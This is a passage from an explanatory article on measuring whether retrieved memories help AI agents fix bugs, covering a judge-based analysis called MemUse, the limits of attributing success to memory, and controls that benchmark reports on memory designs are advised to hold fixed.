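By this method, between 71.5% and 98.6% of the entries in an average delivery were irrelevant, depending on the setup. Of the relevant entries, 51% to 80% went unused, meaning that the agent didn't act on them, open a fuller version or mention them. The agents acted on 714 entries. The judge rated 421 of these actions as helpful, 16 as harmful and 64 as making no difference, and couldn't determine the effect of the other 213.

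Of the 383 runs in which a memory helped, 89 still failed. In one of these, a memory led the agent to repair part of a bug, but the agent ignored the memory's advice about the other part. Of the 16 runs with a harmful memory, five succeeded, including one in which the agent went to the wrong component first and then recovered.

The reverse error, crediting memory with successes it didn't cause, would be easier to make. In 71 runs, an agent with memory fixed a bug that all four baseline runs had failed to fix. The judge found a helpful use of memory in only six of those 71 runs, and in 64 the agent hadn't acted on any memory. Most of these successes were probably due to ordinary variation between runs.

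MemUse can't prove what a memory caused. Xu and colleagues say that its verdicts describe observed behaviour, "not a counterfactual effect on task success". The judge examines a single run, which can't show what the agent would have done without the memory. Of the 383 runs with a helpful memory, 260 were on bugs that the agent had fixed in every baseline run, so it would probably have fixed them without the memory. The judge could also miss an influence that left no trace, such as irrelevant entries distracting the model.

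Measuring the effect of one memory requires an intervention. A tester can rerun the task from the same point with that memory deleted, or randomly withhold memories over many runs and compare the results. Researchers have used both methods, which show whether a memory changed the result but take more work than reading existing records. MemUse's main attraction is that it only needs those records.

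The unchanged score also doesn't show that these memory systems are useless for other tasks. An agent with no memory fixed 73% of the bugs, so most of these tasks don't depend on history. An agent does need history to send the June parcel to the right address, because the new address can't be worked out from the order.

### What to hold fixed and what to report

Before a report credits a memory design with a higher score, it should do the following:

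- Use the same model and version to answer in every setup, and name any model that writes memories. Testing at least two model families shows whether the result depends on the model.
- Name the embedding model, and include a plain search over the original text that uses the same one, along with a random-passage control.
- Keep the instructions and the presentation of retrieved text the same, since Liu and colleagues changed their results considerably by displaying remembered rules differently.
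- Score every setup on the same questions with the same judge. State how many runs crashed and how the score treats them, and report refusals separately.
- Give the time, model calls and money spent on writing memories as well as on answering.
- Repeat the runs, and state the length of the histories and the kind of task.

Some systems don't let a tester control all of this. Mem0 uses a default embedding model unless the developer changes it, and a tester may have no information about how a closed product's search works. The tester can then report what they couldn't match, as *MemDelta* does for its two OpenAI embedding models.

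To support a claim about a general approach, such as summaries or graphs, researchers need to test more than one implementation of it. Mishra and Mishra's results with summaries, for example, depended heavily on how they produced the summaries.

Without these controls, a higher score still supports the claim that the complete setup (agent, model, search, instructions and budget) did better on these questions. On the 88 questions in *MemDelta*, someone choosing between Mem0 and the MiniLM search as they came would have been right to expect more correct answers from Mem0. But a developer who concluded that extracting facts was the reason might have spent months building an extraction system, when replacing the embedding model would have done just as well on those questions.
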